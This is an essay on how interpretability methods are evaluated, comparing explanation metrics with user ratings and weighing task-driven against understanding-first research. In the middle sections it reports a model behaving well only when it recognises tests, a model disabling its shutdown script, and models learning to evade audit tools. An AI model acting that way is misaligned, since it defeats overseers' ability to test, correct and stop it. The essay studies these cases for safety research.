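*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared seven scores for counterfactual explanations with people's ratings. These explanations describe a change to the input that would alter the model's decision. No score, and no consistent combination of scores, matched the ratings across the datasets. A correlation found on one dataset could change direction on another.

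The most detailed study of this kind is an audit of Shapley values, the feature scores behind SHAP. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions that differ in how they replace a missing feature. Thirty-seven people, only five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets, including real card payments. For each case they saw the model's risk score, usually with an explanation, and decided whether the case was risky. They also rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear.

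The table shows five of the eight versions. The last three columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The accuracy and confidence ratios are relative to no explanation, and the clarity ratio is relative to the average explanation.

| Replacement for a missing feature | Insertion score | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| The feature's average | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
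| Independent random draws | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Draws that fit the known features | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Draws from cases with chosen model outputs | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. This is worse for an auditor than no effect, because a confident but wrong report is harder to correct.

The benchmark scores poorly predicted people's reactions. The version with the best insertion score was one of the most confusing, and the version people found clearest had one of the two lowest insertion scores. Across all eight versions, the published averages give a τ of about −0.5 between insertion score and clarity, though eight versions are too few to rule out chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a more careful case-by-case analysis, adjusting for the difficulty of the case and the person's experience,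 and found that none of the standard scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features, which designers often assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence.

Part of the mismatch may come from the display. People saw only the four largest feature scores, while the benchmark used all of them.

The accuracy result is also uncertain. For the version with the highest odds ratio, 1.19, the published standard error gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If someone is right 80% of the time without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.7 would raise that to 87%, so the study can't exclude a worthwhile gain. And because it found no reliable differences in accuracy, it had no accuracy ranking to compare with the benchmark scores. The study shows that these scores don't predict whether people like an explanation or trust their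 own decision, but it leaves open whether they predict better decisions.

### The case for checkable tasks

If easily computed scores predict so little, researchers need another way to tell whether interpretability is progressing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in late 2025, proposes that researchers judge their work by success on tasks with a checkable result. The team calls these "proxy tasks" because they stand in for the final goal of making future AI systems safe. A task is suitable if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to that goal.

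The team bases its argument partly on its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, and now thinks it would have learned much faster by testing them on tasks. Nobody could say how useful a smaller reconstruction error was. The team learned much more from finding that SAE probes did not generalise better than ordinary ones.

The DeepMind team's best example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction representing test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple steering direction. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the direction might have contained ideas related to misalignment,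 which could have caused the bad behaviour, but considers this unlikely.

Judging methods by tasks also lets researchers stop when something simple works. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so the team did not need to examine its activations.

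Researchers could get better at the task without getting closer to the goal, for example by building a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions. To guard against this, the team keeps looking for ways that success at the task could fail to advance the goal, and changes the task when it finds one. This is sensible, but it relies on researchers noticing the problem, and the SAE work shows that this can take a long time.

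### The case for understanding first

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares task-driven work to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals little, and together they can give a misleading picture. Full understanding is more like using a debugger, which shows the program's whole state and may let the programmer discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and a developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

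On this view, early task scores undervalue research that becomes useful later. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives examples. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for a different type of model. The discovery of register tokens improved vision transformers. Both discoveries would probably have scored low on a task chosen in advance to measure audit success.

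*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) adds that comparison with black-box baselines distorts the field. White-box research requires resources that the baselines don't, so only projects that beat a baseline survive, whether or not they explain anything.

Gao still proposes tests for interpretability methods. One replaces a model's activations with ones predicted from the explanations and checks whether the model still works. Another removes everything outside a proposed circuit, the small part of a network said to produce a behaviour. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so researchers have to use weaker versions, which show some progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels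 and neurons, but in models trained from scratch to be easier to interpret.

One good reply to this is that the historical examples are successes chosen in hindsight, without counting the projects that failed, and that they improved models' performance rather than our ability to audit them. Full understanding may also be impossible. As a comment on Gao's essay points out, a complete answer to any question about a model has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that would change the answer. Backup mechanisms in large networks make this harder. If researchers settle for good approximate arguments, their work starts to resemble pragmatic research. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams*, a 2023 essay in favour of building foundations first, admitted that the path from those foundations to larger models had often been unclear.

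These replies are enough for someone choosing tools for an audit next month. They are weaker as advice on what research to fund, and the DeepMind team concedes that some of the field should keep doing undirected basic science.

### Problems with no known answer

The other objection to checkable tasks, which is harder to answer, is that they favour problems that other methods can solve. Researchers can score a tool only if they know the right answer, so they must have planted it or found it some other way. On such problems, an interpretability tool will tend to look redundant. CHIVE, for example, covers only behaviours that a prompt edit can explain. Auditors most want help with strategic deception, but there are almost no reliably labelled examples of it.

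One reply is that a test can use a problem that has already been solved, as long as the investigator can't solve it the easy way. The DeepMind team suggests imitating an audit of a superhuman AI by forbidding researchers to read the model's outputs and letting them show those outputs only to a weaker model. The researchers' conclusions can still be scored against the known answer. This measures what a tool adds when questioning the model fails, but it can't reproduce every difficulty of a real audit. For example, if developers train models to avoid setting off a tool, the models may learn to evade it. Another comment on Gao's essay suggests that a deep understanding of the model might withstand such training better than current tools do, but nobody has shown that it would.

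Researchers can also test an explanation by its predictions, even when they can't confirm it directly. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example is a neuron in a translation model that may detect either doctors or males. Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations by testing inputs on which their predictions differ, as with the classifier that may recognise either wolves or snow.

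The DeepMind team accepts a successful prediction of this kind as a proxy task, and Gao agrees that a healthy field needs empirical feedback. They disagree about how soon a method should pass an empirical test and whether it also has to beat a simple baseline.

### Evidence that would move each side

Rank correlation could settle part of this disagreement. Researchers could rank a varied set of tools today, both by their scores on checkable tasks and by their scores on Gao's measures of understanding. When a new generation of models arrives, they could measure how much each tool improves audits of those models and see which earlier ranking predicted the results better. If the measures of understanding predicted better, the DeepMind team would have a strong reason to be more patient with methods that do worse than baselines now. If the task scores predicted better, or if several years of finding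 simpler and more faithful circuits produced no predictions that less laborious methods couldn't match, Gao's side would have to explain what the extra understanding was useful for.

The claim about unsolved problems needs different evidence, such as cases where a tool pointed to a fault that questioning had missed, the auditor recorded the finding, and logs or training data later confirmed it. Auditors would also have to record false leads, because a tool that flags enough possible faults will eventually flag a real one. If tools still didn't help auditors in tests where easier methods couldn't find the fault, it would be hard to keep arguing that the benchmarks had only left out the cases where the tools work.
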